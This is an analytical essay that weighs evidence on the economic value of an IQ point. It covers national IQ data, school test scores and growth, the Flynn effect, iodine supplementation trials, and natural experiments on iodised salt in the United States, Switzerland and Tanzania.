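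A third reason is that in some teamwork, one mistake ruins the product. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose ten people each carry out one step, and each gets it right 95% of the time. All ten steps succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If one person improves to 96%, the team's output rises by about 1%. If each person instead produced a separate tenth of the output, a 1% improvement by one person would raise the total by only 0.1%. If all ten improve to 96%, the team's output rises by about 11%.

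These gains are large, but they are spillovers only if pay does not reflect them. An employer who knows that one careful worker protects the work of nine others has good reason to pay that worker more. If the employer does so, the earnings estimates already include the benefit, and adding a separate O-ring gain risks counting it twice.

Jones also argues that able voters are better informed and choose better governments. He cites American surveys in which people with higher IQs favour market-oriented policies, but this evidence will persuade only readers who already think those policies are better. He also cites studies that link national IQ to the quality of institutions, and their value depends on how reliable the national IQ figures are.

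### Can anyone measure the ability of a country?

The best-known national IQ figures are unreliable. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published them in two books in 2002 and 2006. They based their estimates for 113 countries on a mixture of tests that others had run in different years, often without clear evidence that the samples were representative. For another 79 countries, they mostly guessed from the scores of neighbours.

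Lynn and Vanhanen's choice of studies made a large difference to their estimates. They put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa at 67. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues included studies that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out, the average rose to 82. Wicherts and colleagues attributed the remaining gap with Western countries to poorer access to modern education, nutrition and health care. Even well-chosen samples would not solve the problem, because Western tests use flat diagrams and puzzles familiar from Western schools. Children in Mali who scored low on such tests did not do badly on tasks closer to their own lives.

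In 2020 the European Human Behavior and Evolution Association warned researchers that any conclusions drawn from Lynn's data are unsound. Seven scientists asked journals in 2024 to retract his work on national IQ, and also documented its explicitly racist agenda. Estimates of what an IQ point is worth should not depend on these figures.

International school tests are a better source, because pupils in each country sit the same maths and science papers and organisers try to draw representative samples. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) combined twelve rounds of such tests between 1964 and 2003 into one average score for each of 50 countries. They then tested whether countries with higher scores grew faster between 1960 and 2000, after allowing for initial income. Years of schooling and initial income explained a quarter of the differences in growth.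 Adding test scores raised that to about three-quarters, and years of schooling then no longer predicted growth.

The table shows how much annual growth in income per person rises with a one-standard-deviation increase in pupils' test scores. The last column is a rough conversion that treats a standard deviation on these tests as 15 IQ points.

| What the comparison allows for | Percentage points of growth per standard deviation | Per IQ point |
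|---|---|---|
| Initial income and schooling | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| The same, but only comparing countries in the same region | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| Initial income and schooling, without East Asia | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Also openness to trade and secure property rights | about 1.25 | 0.08 |

An extra 0.08 to 0.13 percentage points of annual growth per IQ point makes a country 3% to 5% richer after 40 years. That is two to four times the 1.4% gain in individual earnings, so if the regressions are right, spillovers must be large.

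Wealth may raise test scores, rather than the other way round, because rich countries can spend more on schools, children's health and books. In their 2020 summary, *Education, knowledge capital, and economic growth*, Hanushek and Woessmann describe several checks for this. In 25 countries with early tests, scores up to 1984 predicted growth from 1985 onwards, which cannot have caused the earlier scores. The effect was almost twice as large as in the main results. They also looked at immigrants in the United States. Immigrants from high-scoring countries earned more than those from low-scoring countries if they had gone to school in their home country, but not if they had gone to school in the United States. This suggests that employers were paying for skills taught in school, not for something else about the home country. The result is better evidence about schooling than about innate or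 nutritional differences in ability.

In *The Cost of Ignorance Revisited*, Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) repeated the analysis with the same countries and methods but a different period. Test scores explained 57% of the differences in growth between countries from 1960 to 2000, but only 10% from 1995 to 2014, when more of the tested pupils had grown up and started work. Komatsu and Rappleye conclude that the original relationship is probably a coincidence.

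That conclusion is too strong. Their later period is only 19 years long and includes a global financial crisis, and pupils who sat the 2003 tests had barely started their careers by the end of it. Still, it is troubling that two sensible ways of comparing scores with later growth give such different answers. The same critics report at NORRAG, an education-policy network, that tests of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving have virtually no relationship with growth, even though adults do the work. Fifty countries that differ in many ways are probably too few to settle the question.

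The effect may also depend on how developed a country is. Breton found that higher scores raised growth in countries where people averaged no more than 7.5 years of schooling in 1985, but not in countries where they averaged more. Hanushek and Woessmann found an effect in both groups, but a larger one in poorer countries. If either finding is right, the extra national gain is most likely where nutrition programmes work.

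### Did productivity follow the Flynn effect?

The rise in scores across generations offers a rough test of these numbers. The Louisville children's gain of about three points per decade adds up to about 12 points over 40 years. Terviö's figures imply that Finnish conscripts born about 13 years after 1962 scored about 6 points higher than those born that year. If IQ points make countries productive, gains of this size should have raised productivity noticeably.

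The largest estimates do not fit the US record. At 0.08 to 0.13 percentage points of annual growth per IQ point, a 12-point rise should have lifted growth by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points a year once the higher-scoring children had filled the workforce. Instead, US productivity growth gradually declined between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Other forces may have offset the gain, but they would have had to be very strong. Another possible explanation is that high-scoring countries grow fast because they copy technology from abroad more quickly. That would help a country whose scores pull ahead of others, but it would do much less when scores rise everywhere.

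Smaller values remain possible. If one point raises the level of output by 1%, the Flynn effect, at three points a decade, adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. In a country whose productivity grows by 2% a year, that is 15% of the total, too little to distinguish from the effects of computers, oil prices and longer schooling. At 3% per point, it would add 0.9 percentage points a year, or nearly half of all growth, which is hard to believe, though not impossible.

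The test has two weaknesses. First, scores rose most on tasks with blocks and pictures, and those gains may matter less at work than a broad gain would. Second, economic changes caused some of the rise in scores. *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills* (Hermo, Pällysaho and colleagues) found that Swedish employers increasingly rewarded logical reasoning over vocabulary. The paper's model attributes 37% of the rise in Swedish reasoning scores to such changes in pay, presumably because families and schools responded to them. Reasoning improved while knowledge of words declined, so part of the Flynn effect may be a shift from one skill to another.

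### Three values for an IQ point

The evidence supports a range of values for how much output per hour would rise if a whole workforce made a lasting one-point gain in general ability. Each value in the table is a one-time increase in the level of output per hour, not in its growth rate.

| | Output per hour, per IQ point | For a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 2% |
| Middle | 1% | 4% |
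| High | 3% | about 12% |

The low value is based on the assumptions that people get better at the jobs they would have had anyway, that the lower estimates of validity are right, and that there are no spillovers. The middle value is the 1.4% gain in individual earnings, reduced by somewhat under a third to account for extra hours and for rewards that depend on rank. It happens to match Sandberg's assumption.

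The high value of 3% is the gain that the most cautious of Hanushek and Woessmann's regressions implies after 40 years. Adding the 1.4% in earnings to the generous estimate of 1.5% from extra invention gives about the same total. Given the Flynn effect, 3% is better treated as an upper limit than a likely outcome.

The middle value is the best single guess, but the deduction for rank is a judgement, and the earnings data come from rich countries before AI could do much skilled work. Studies that track the wages of people who received iodine as children avoid some of these assumptions because they measure a real programme's effect directly.

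## Does correcting iodine deficiency raise intelligence?

Sandberg's income estimate assumed that ending iodine deficiency would add about 13 IQ points. A gain that large is possible in severely deficient populations, but hardly any such populations remain. Most deficiency today is mild, and trials have not shown that correcting mild deficiency in pregnant women makes their children more intelligent.

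### How a shortage of iodine harms the brain

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, uses iodine to make hormones, chiefly thyroxine. These hormones control the rate of metabolism in adults, and in a fetus they also help build the brain. Nerve cells depend on them to form, move to their proper places, connect with one another and grow the fatty sheaths that speed up their signals (Ma and Brough, 2025, *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*).

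When someone eats too little iodine, their thyroxine level falls and the pituitary gland releases a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The thyroid grows, sometimes into a visible swelling called a goitre. A larger thyroid makes better use of scarce iodine, so it can make up for a slight shortage, but not a severe one.

The fetus is especially vulnerable to iodine deficiency because its thyroid does not work until about the twelfth week of pregnancy. *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment*, a review of cohort studies, puts the start later, at 18 to 20 weeks. Until its thyroid works, the fetus gets all its thyroxine from its mother, whose need for iodine has risen by about half.

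Nerve cells form and settle into place during a limited period, so iodine given later restores thyroid hormone but cannot repeat those steps. In the worst cases, the child has congenital iodine deficiency syndrome, formerly called cretinism, which combines profound intellectual disability with stunted growth and often deafness. Gwern's *Iodine and Adult IQ meta-analysis*, a compilation by a pseudonymous independent researcher, describes two attempts at late treatment. In Papua New Guinea, researchers gave iodine to the comparison group of an earlier trial when the children were up to six years old. Ten years later, they still lagged behind children whose mothers had received iodine before the birth. In China, 28 severely deficient people aged 14 to 52 made no gains on mental tests after treatment.

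When an iodine shortage later in life lowers thyroid hormone, it slows thinking even in people whose brains developed normally, but this can improve when the hormone recovers. Trials in schoolchildren can detect only this reversible effect, not what the children would have gained if their mothers had gotten enough iodine.

### Measuring deficiency

The body excretes more than 90% of dietary iodine in urine, so surveys measure the concentration there in micrograms per litre (µg/L). The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies a population by the median among its schoolchildren. A median below 20 µg/L means severe deficiency, 20–49 moderate and 50–99 mild (Croce, Chiovato and colleagues, 2022, *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy*). Pregnant women need more iodine, so the WHO treats any median below 150 µg/L among them as insufficient.

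These thresholds apply to groups. One person's reading varies widely from day to day, so a single sample cannot show whether that person is deficient. Studies that compare one urine sample from each mother with her child's test score will misclassify many mothers.

### Comparing deficient places with others

The largest estimates come from comparing people in iodine-poor areas with people elsewhere. In 1994, Bleichrodt and Born combined 18 such studies and found an average gap of 13.5 IQ points. Feyrer, Politi and Weil point out in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2013) that this widely cited figure rests mainly on simple comparisons, which can't establish that iodine caused the gap.

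Geography makes the problem worse. Most iodine comes from the sea, and rain carries it inland over thousands of years. Glaciers and erosion strip it from the soil, so mountain villages far from the coast are often deficient. These villages also tend to be poor and far from good schools and clinics, and their children may also lack iron or protein. If, say, 5 of the 13 points came from those disadvantages, iodised salt would add only 8.

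A later review of studies in children aged five and under estimated that deficiency lowers IQ by 6.9 to 10.2 points. It included both trials and comparisons, but only two of its studies were randomised. *Did iodized salt raise the IQ of 50 million Americans* (2016), an analysis by Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective donations, notes that the reviewers themselves warned that some of the designs were weak.

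### What the trials found

The best-known trial in a severely deficient area began in Papua New Guinea in 1966. Researchers injected alternate families with iodised oil and the rest with salt water. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, reports that four years later 26 of 406 children in the untreated group (6.4%) had cretinism, against 7 of 412 in the treated group (1.7%). If cretinism lowers a child's IQ by 50 points, preventing those cases alone raises the average by a little over 2 points.

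It is less clear whether the other children also became more intelligent. A 2013 review by Zhou and colleagues, which Gwern quotes, found that iodine in severely deficient regions reduced cretinism and improved some movement skills but did not raise childhood intelligence. Only two trials had measured intelligence, so this is weak evidence against a gain. Researchers are unlikely to run a better trial, because giving a placebo to severely deficient pregnant women would now be unethical.

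There are more trials in schoolchildren. GiveWell examined six, each with 149 to 310 children aged roughly 5 to 12. Most compared a dose of iodised oil with a placebo. Four reported enough data for GiveWell to calculate an overall effect, converted to IQ points in the last column.

| Trial | Median urinary iodine, treated group (µg/L) | Median urinary iodine, placebo group (µg/L) | Gain in IQ points |
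|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2009 | 66 to 145 | 62 to 81 | 3 |
| Albania, 2006 | 42 to 172 | 44 to 49 | 4 |
| Bangladesh, 2001 | 35 to 87 | 36 to 42 | 0 |
| Malawi, 1994 | 19 to 53, then back to 23 | no change from 19 | 13 |

(The Bangladesh figures are geometric means.)

GiveWell gives most weight to the trials in New Zealand and Albania, which were well run and left the treated children with plenty of iodine. The average effect in those two trials was 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, which GiveWell rounds to 4. The other two results are harder to interpret. The treated children in Bangladesh were still mildly deficient at the end, which may be why they gained nothing. The Malawi trial found the biggest effect even though the children's iodine had almost returned to its starting level.

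Even the two better trials leave room for doubt. Both lasted about six months, so nobody knows whether the gains persisted. Each used several mental tests, so the researchers could have emphasised the favourable results. A later analysis of both trials found a gain in processing speed but not in reasoning when it used raw scores, and a gain in reasoning when it used adjusted scores.

Gwern pooled a wider set of studies of iodine given after birth and was more sceptical. Two common methods of averaging gave effects of 0.62 and 0.26 standard deviations. The difference came mostly from the Malawi data, for which Gwern used only the test of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). On that test the treated children appeared to gain three to four standard deviations, or about 45 to 60 IQ points, which is not believable. Without the Malawi data, the average effect was 0.22 standard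 deviations, or 3.3 IQ points.

Gwern's estimate is almost the same as GiveWell's. The two differ mainly in their conclusions, because Gwern was asking whether iodine would help healthy adults. The compilation includes British pensioners and American teenagers who took multivitamins, and the more rigorous Western studies tended to find effects close to zero. Those results are a good reason to doubt that well-nourished people would benefit, but they are weaker evidence about deficient children, for whom a gain of 3 or 4 IQ points remains a reasonable estimate.

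### American recruits and iodised salt

To measure the permanent effect, researchers need to compare people whose mothers had enough iodine in early pregnancy with similar people whose mothers did not. Feyrer and colleagues found both groups in American military records.

Salt companies began selling iodised salt in Michigan in May 1924 and across the country that autumn. The benefit should have been large where people lacked iodine and close to zero elsewhere. The study used medical examinations of First World War draftees, which recorded goitre in 151 regions, and classed the quarter of regions with the most goitre as deficient. It compared over two million white men, born between 1920 and 1928, who joined the army around the Second World War.

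All these men took a test much like an IQ test, but the only surviving scores are from a few months of 1943, too early to be useful. The study instead used the branch to which the army assigned each man. For part of the war, the Army Air Forces were entitled to recruits with higher scores. From February 1942, for instance, 75% of the men they received were supposed to have scored above average. If iodine made men from goitre areas more able, those born after 1924 should have been more likely to end up in the Air Forces.

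Compared with men born in 1924 and men from other regions, those born in goitre areas in 1925 were 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points more likely to join the Air Forces, depending on the statistical method. For those born in 1926, the increase was 6.8 to 8.7 points. These increases are large, since only about 14% of all recruits went to the Air Forces.

Converting a rise in the share of men joining the Air Forces into IQ points requires a model of how the army chose them. Feyrer and colleagues assume that 70% of Air Forces recruits had above-average scores. That would happen if the Air Forces filled 60% of their places at random from all recruits and the other 40% at random from the above-average ones. If men from deficient areas average 85 and everyone else averages 100, about 23% of men from deficient areas score above the overall average, compared with 60% of the others. The model then gives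 men from deficient areas a 10.9% chance of joining the Air Forces and the others a 15.0% chance. If iodised salt closes the IQ gap, it also closes this gap of 4.1 percentage points, so an increase of that size implies a gain of 15 IQ points.

In the study, iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. The average gain across the whole country was about 3.5 points, roughly as much as the Flynn effect adds in a decade.

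The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 15 points. Under the same model, the lowest estimate for 1925 implies a gain of only about 9 points, and every estimate for 1926 implies more than 30. Two of the 1926 estimates are above the model's maximum, which is about 7.5 percentage points however large the IQ gap. Feyrer and colleagues reject the largest results as implausible. They accept 15 points partly because it agrees with Bleichrodt and Born, so their study doesn't independently support the older figure. In an earlier draft, they inferred a gain of a quarter to half a standard deviation, or about 4 to 8 points.

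The timing of the effect also raises doubts. Nearly all the men born in 1926 enlisted in 1944 or later, after the Air Forces had lost their priority. Air Forces recruits were still more likely than other recruits to have finished high school, so some selection continued, but assignment was less closely linked to ability among the men born in 1926, for whom the effect looks strongest. Men born in goitre areas in 1921, too early to benefit in the womb, were also about 2 percentage points more likely to join the Air Forces than those born in 1924, which is not far below the lowest estimate for 1925.

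Feyrer and colleagues also checked 58 other medical conditions in the same draft records, and the results are somewhat reassuring. If healthier diets or better schools had caused the change, many of those conditions should have shown the same pattern as goitre. Only six did, and Feyrer and colleagues suggest how each might be linked to iodine. Giving What We Can found this check persuasive. The study makes it likely that iodised salt raised ability in the worst-affected areas, by about 4 to 15 points.

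Iodised salt also killed people. Years of iodine shortage can cause lumps in the thyroid that overproduce hormone when iodine suddenly becomes plentiful. This causes a racing heartbeat and weight loss, and it can be fatal. Between 1921 and 1926, the US death rate from this disease almost doubled, from 2.1 to 4 per 100,000. Feyrer and colleagues attribute at least 10,000 deaths between 1925 and 1942 to iodised salt, mostly among older people in goitre areas. In Tasmania, where iodine intake rose in the late 1960s, GiveWell's figures imply a much lower toll of 0.63 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The danger fades as generations grow up with enough iodine, but a country with severe deficiency should raise its intake gradually and watch for thyroid disease.

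### Mild deficiency in pregnancy

Pregnant women in many countries are mildly iodine deficient, and several cohort studies suggest that this affects their children's cognition. In Britain, children whose mothers had low iodine in pregnancy were more likely to have poor verbal IQ scores at eight and weaker reading at nine. An analysis of three European cohorts, which Croce and colleagues summarise, found a link with verbal IQ only when researchers had measured the mother's iodine in the first 14 weeks of pregnancy, a biologically plausible pattern. But women who get enough iodine may also eat better in other ways, and adjusting for education and smoking does not remove every such difference.

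The largest trial gave 832 pregnant women in India and Thailand either 200 micrograms of iodine a day or a placebo. At about five and a half, the children in both groups did equally well on tests of mental development. But many of the Indian women already had enough iodine, so *Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women Does Not Improve Maternal Thyroid* (Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues, 2020) reports results for the Thai women alone. Their median urinary iodine was 112 µg/L, which is mildly deficient for pregnant women. The children of those who took iodine scored 0.2 to 2.0 points lower on every part of the IQ test, but the differences were not significant.

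This result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers calculated that they needed 142 children in each group to detect a 5-point difference, but they tested only 77 and 80, so the margin of error is nearly 5 points in either direction. The women in the placebo group also became almost iodine-sufficient during pregnancy, which narrowed the difference in iodine status between the groups. On average, women joined the trial at 11 weeks of pregnancy, after much of the period when the fetus depends entirely on its mother's thyroxine.

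An Australian trial adds very little because its funder withdrew after only 59 women had joined (Zhou and colleagues, *The effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on early childhood neurodevelopment*). The children of treated mothers scored 2.3 points lower on the cognitive test at 18 months, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7.8 points lower to 3.2 points higher.

Reviews reach similar conclusions. Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring*, found no significant improvement in mental development across four trials and four cohorts. Ma and Brough call the effect of supplements in mildly deficient regions uncertain. They suggest that tablets may come too late to refill a woman's iodine stores, and that a sudden increase in iodine may briefly suppress the thyroid. In the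 Thai trial, thyroxine fell slightly more in the women who took iodine, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Iodised salt could work better than iodine tablets because women eat it for years before they conceive. *Interconnected Developmental Trajectories of the Brain, Gut, and Sleep in Early Life* describes an Italian study in which 6.4% of women who had used iodised salt for at least two years before pregnancy had thyroid disorders, compared with 36.8% of those who started at conception. However, the women chose when to start, and the study did not test their children's intelligence.

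Too much iodine during pregnancy may also harm a child's cognitive development. Among 794 pregnant women in Australia, those with the lowest and highest intakes had the children with the poorest cognitive and language scores. Scores began to decline at intakes above roughly 350 to 370 micrograms a day, not far above the 250 that the WHO recommends in pregnancy. The evidence is observational, and studies of other cohorts have found different results.

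### Who is still deficient?

Iodine deficiency is a much smaller problem than it was because salt iodisation has spread so widely. According to the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition's *Nourishing Progress* (2026), 151 countries fortify salt, up from 25 in 1990. According to UNICEF's *Worldwide, 89 per cent of people consume iodized salt*, the 11% who did not consume it in 2020 numbered nearly a billion. Coverage was lowest in eastern and southern Africa, at just over 80%.

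UNICEF's figure includes salt with any amount of iodine. Iodine Global Network's *Tackling iodine deficiency in Lebanon through knowledge and partnership* (2025) found that 49% of households in Lebanon had salt with a meaningful amount of iodine, and only 8% of salt met the national standard. Yet adolescent girls there had an adequate median iodine level of 131 µg/L, presumably because they also got iodine from other foods. Salt coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many people are deficient.

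*Iodine Intake from Universal Salt Iodization Programs and Hashimoto's Thyroiditis* reports that, based on urinary iodine, 26 countries still had insufficient intake in 2023 and 15 had too much. Severe deficiency has almost disappeared at the national level. GiveWell reports that in 2012, 23 countries were mildly deficient, nine were moderately deficient and none was severely deficient, although small pockets of severe deficiency may remain.

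Several rich countries have insufficient iodine intake. *Iodine Content of Commercially Available Iodized Salts in Hungary* reports that the Iodine Global Network's 2025 scorecard lists Finland, Germany, Norway and Sweden as insufficient. In the United States, CDC (2026) finds borderline mild deficiency among women of reproductive age. National classifications can also miss deficiency in pregnant women, because they rely on data from schoolchildren. The Iodine Global Network told the World Health Assembly that most countries with data have adequate iodine among schoolchildren but fewer do among pregnant women, and that the data are often out of date.

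One analysis of 61 studies, cited by Ma and Brough, estimated that 53% of pregnant women worldwide get too little iodine. This may be an overestimate, since the figure was 51% even in countries with adequate iodine. If researchers classify women by single urine samples, half will appear deficient whenever the group's median is exactly at the threshold. The same problem affects older global totals, such as Bostrom and Roache's figure of two billion.

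### How many points, for which populations?

The table gives a judgement of how much average IQ would rise if a population with each degree of deficiency began getting enough iodine before its children were conceived.

| Deficiency | Median in schoolchildren (µg/L) | Likely gain in average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | below 20 | 5–13 points |
| Moderate | 20–49 | 2–7 points |
| Mild | 50–99 | 0–3 points |
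| None | 100 or more | 0 |

The upper estimate for severe deficiency is based on the old comparisons, with little adjustment. The lower estimate adds the 2 points from preventing cretinism to a gain of about 3 points, similar to that in the better school trials. For moderate deficiency, the lower estimate of 2 points is the average of the Albanian and Bangladeshi results, and the upper estimate of 7 is the low end of the range in the review of young children. For mild deficiency, the estimates run from zero, based on the null result in Thailand, to the 3-point gain in New Zealand. The true figure is probably nearer zero, because the New Zealand gain may not have lasted.

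Sandberg's estimate of 13 points therefore fits only at the top of the first row. A 4-point gain is a fair estimate for a moderately deficient country, but too high for Germany or the United States.

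## Did children who got more iodine earn more as adults?

If an IQ point is worth about 1% of output, a 4-point gain from iodine should raise adult pay by about 4%. No trial has followed children long enough to check this, so economists have used natural experiments, comparing the adult lives of people born before and after iodine supplementation began in the United States, Switzerland and Tanzania. Similar studies in China and Denmark cover only school results.

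Most of the 11% rise in American incomes came from women who would otherwise have had no income of their own. Among people who had an income, the rise was only 1–2%, so the 11% figure doesn't clearly support Sandberg's estimate of at least 10%.

### American women went out to work

*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) used much the same method as Feyrer and colleagues' study of army recruits, but with census records, which include women and report incomes. It compared people born in 1920–23, before iodised salt, with people born in 1924–27, while it was spreading, and in 1928–31, when it far outsold plain salt. The censuses of 1950 to 1980 show how they were doing between the ages of 19 and 60.

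As with the recruits, if iodine had an effect, people born later should have gained more in places with a lot of goitre. In the same First World War draft records, 0.03% of men from Florida and 2.7% of men from Idaho had goitre. The study compares states within each of nine regions, so that the South catching up with the North, for example, is not mistaken for an effect of iodine.

The table shows results for people born in 1928–31. Each figure is how much more the outcome changed in a state at the 75th percentile for goitre than in a state at the 25th. Dollar amounts are in 1999 prices.

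| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In the labour force | +1.2 percentage points | no change |
| Income including non-earners, on the study's main scale | +15% | +3% (not significant) |
| Income including non-earners, in dollars | +$218 (2.5%) | +$328 (1.1%) |
| Income of those who had any | +2% (not significant) | +1.4% (borderline) |
| Schooling | +0.07 years (borderline) | +0.03 years (not significant) |

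The 15% and the 2.5% come from the same women. Economists usually study percentage changes in income by taking logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and many of these women had no income. Adhvaryu and colleagues therefore used a substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

ln(income + √(income² + 1))

For anyone with a substantial income, this works like a logarithm, so a 1% raise adds 0.01. But it is zero for someone with no income and about 10.3 for someone with $15,000. One woman who goes from nothing to $15,000 moves the average as much as about 1,000 women who each get a 1% raise. If 1.4 in every 100 women gained an income of that size, that would produce nearly all of the 15%.

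The size of the estimated effect depends on the unit of money. If the study had counted income in thousands of dollars, the estimated rise for women would have been roughly 5% with the same data. The 11% estimate for the whole population also depends on the unit. In plain dollars, average income for men and women together rose by about 1.4%.

So women gained mostly by working more, which raised the country's total output more than its output per hour. Adhvaryu and colleagues value the additional employment at almost $2 billion a year in 2016 prices. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out any unpaid work at home that the women gave up.

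Women who had benefited from iodine were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force at ages 19 to 40, but this difference also disappeared by their forties and fifties. They married about a quarter of a year later, to slightly better-educated husbands, and had family incomes nearly 2% higher in later life. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that some of them could afford to stop working. As evidence, they find that the employment effect lasted among women with below-average family incomes. Women who had not benefited from iodine may also have caught up.

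Men's labour force participation had less room to rise, because about 90% of them were in the labour force anyway. Female fetuses may also be more sensitive to a mother's shortage of thyroid hormone, but in the study this is a secondary explanation. Schooling cannot explain much for either sex, since women's schooling rose by about two weeks. More able teenagers may learn more by staying at school, but they can also earn more by leaving, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

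The study's checks are fairly reassuring. Data on people born in 1916–19 show no sign that high-goitre states were already following a different trend. The results for women also hold after adjustment for malaria, hookworm, the Depression, school-leaving laws and wartime mobilisation. Excluding the southern states hardly changes the estimated effect on women's employment, but the effect on their income shrinks from 15% to 11% and is no longer statistically significant.

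### Do the American IQ and income results fit together?

Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by 15 points, and the other evidence supports a gain of about 4 to 15. These gains should not be compared with the 1.4% rise in men's pay, because the two studies measure different changes in deficiency. The IQ estimate is for the most deficient quarter of the population, whereas the income estimate is for a gap of 0.71 percentage points in state goitre rates.

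Goitre rates averaged about 1.6% in the worst-affected quarter of states and 0.2% in the rest, a gap of 1.4 percentage points, or about twice 0.71 points. If the effect on pay grows in proportion, men in the worst-affected states gained about 2.8% in pay, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 6%. Dividing 2.8% by 4 to 15 IQ points gives a rough estimate of 0.2% to 0.7% of pay per point.

That is probably too low. Feyrer and colleagues used smaller regions than states, so the gap between their worst-affected regions and the rest was probably wider still. The goitre rate in someone's state of birth is also a poor guide to whether their mother lacked iodine, and this kind of error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. But even if pay rose by 6%, a gain of 15 IQ points would mean a rise of only 0.4% per point. Either the IQ gain was much nearer to 4 points, or each extra point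 raised these men's pay by much less than the 1.4% that recent American studies find.

### Better jobs in Switzerland

Switzerland had some of the worst iodine deficiency in the world and was the first country to iodise its salt, in 1922. Each canton had to approve the new salt, and some waited much longer than others. Aargau did not switch until 1952. Politi used these delays in *The effects of the generalized use of iodized salt on occupational patterns* (2010).

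Politi identified where deficiency had been worst using the records of Heinrich Bircher, a Swiss doctor who had recorded goitre among recruits in every town and village between 1875 and 1880. In the worst-affected places, home to a quarter of the population, at least 11.7% of recruits had goitre. Politi matched these records to the 1970 census, which gives the birthplaces and jobs of 1.6 million working people born between 1900 and 1944.

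In districts where goitre was common, a canton's complete switch to iodised salt in the year before someone's birth raised their chance of becoming a manager, professional or technician by 3.2 percentage points. This is a sizeable effect, since about a quarter of all workers had such jobs. The switch had no effect in districts where goitre was rare and iodine should have made little difference. This comparison is the best reason to believe the result, because a general improvement in Swiss schools or health would probably have helped both kinds of district.

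The effect was smaller when Politi compared people born before and after the jump in a canton's iodised salt sales. By that method, men in high-goitre districts gained 1.2 to 1.5 points. The results for women are less reliable, because only 36% of them had jobs in 1970.

Politi estimates the wage gain at 1.9% of median annual earnings in the abstract of a later version. The 2010 paper has data on people's occupations but not their wages, so this figure is presumably based on typical pay for each kind of job. Swiss pay in 2007 suggests a smaller gain. Full-time workers in the better occupations then had a median income at least 19,000 francs higher than other workers did, and 3.2% of 19,000 francs is about 600 francs, or roughly 1% of a typical salary.

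Estimates based on job titles miss any gain to people who did the same job better. But they overstate the country's gain if some of the people who moved up took jobs that others would have had.

### The dispute over Tanzania

Tanzania is the only poor country among these cases with evidence on adult work. In the 1980s, an average of about 40% of people in its districts had goitre. In 1986 the government began distributing iodised oil capsules in the worst-affected districts, giving priority to women of childbearing age. One capsule can protect a woman's pregnancies for several years. Local offices were slow to organise the work and some capsules expired, so the programme reached districts at different times.

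These delays created a natural experiment. Field, Robles and Torero (2009), in *Iodine deficiency and schooling attainment in Tanzania*, used the dates to estimate how likely each child was to have had enough iodine in the womb. They found that protected children completed 0.35 to 0.56 more years of school than siblings and other children without protection. Those are big gains for children aged only 10 to 13, and the effect was larger for girls. The working-paper version, *The Cognitive Link Between Geography and Development*, adds that the true effect could be larger, because weak evidence suggested that the capsules also saved some children's lives. If those children were frailer than average, they would have lowered the treated group's results.

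Bengtsson, Sävje and Swartling Peterson (2020), in *Fetal Iodine Deficiency and Schooling*, reanalysed the same data and reproduced the original results exactly. But they questioned four of the choices behind them:

- The original analysis adjusted for each child's place in the birth order, but the computer code did not sort the children correctly by date of birth. The order was essentially random.
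- It also adjusted for the education of the household head's spouse. This removed every single-parent household, about 21% of the sample.
- It left out 14-year-olds, although the programme had reached children of that age. Including them makes the sample 22% larger.
- It calculated year of birth as 2000 minus the child's age, although a quarter of the interviews took place in 2001.

Correcting any one of these makes little difference, but when Bengtsson and colleagues corrected all four, the effect fell to less than a third of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

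They then tried to improve the estimate by adding four more data sets, which made the sample almost four times as large, and by better modelling how long a capsule protects a pregnancy. They still found no effect. An earlier version of the work, Bengtsson, Peterson and Sävje's *Revisiting the Educational Effects of Fetal Iodine Deficiency* (2013), had reported no evidence of a lasting benefit. The 2020 paper concludes more cautiously that the data cannot settle the question, because nobody knows exactly when the capsules arrived, which mothers took them or when each child was in the womb. FORRT's *Iodine Deficiency and Schooling Attainment in Tanzania*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

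The closest evidence comes from *The Long-Run Economic Consequences of Iodine Supplementation* (Araújo, Carrillo and Sampaio, 2021), which used Tanzania's 2012 census to study 1.2 million people born between 1977 and 1994. Those with full protection in the womb had 0.17 more years of schooling, mainly because more of them went on to secondary school. They were no more likely to have a job, but they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have a skilled job and correspondingly less likely to work on their own farms.

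The census did not record wages, so Araújo and colleagues assigned each person the average pay for their occupation, sex and region, taken from a smaller survey. By this measure, the programme raised income by 1.4%, or by 2.1% after adjusting for people the capsules never reached. As in Switzerland, this leaves out any gain within an occupation, such as that of a farmer who became better at farming.

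Araújo and colleagues do not cite the replication, although it bears directly on their results. Some of its criticisms don't apply to their study, because they do not adjust for birth order or a spouse's education, and they include everyone in the relevant age range. But they took the campaign dates and most of the assumptions about how long a capsule lasts from Field and colleagues. If the dates are wrong, both studies are wrong about who was protected.

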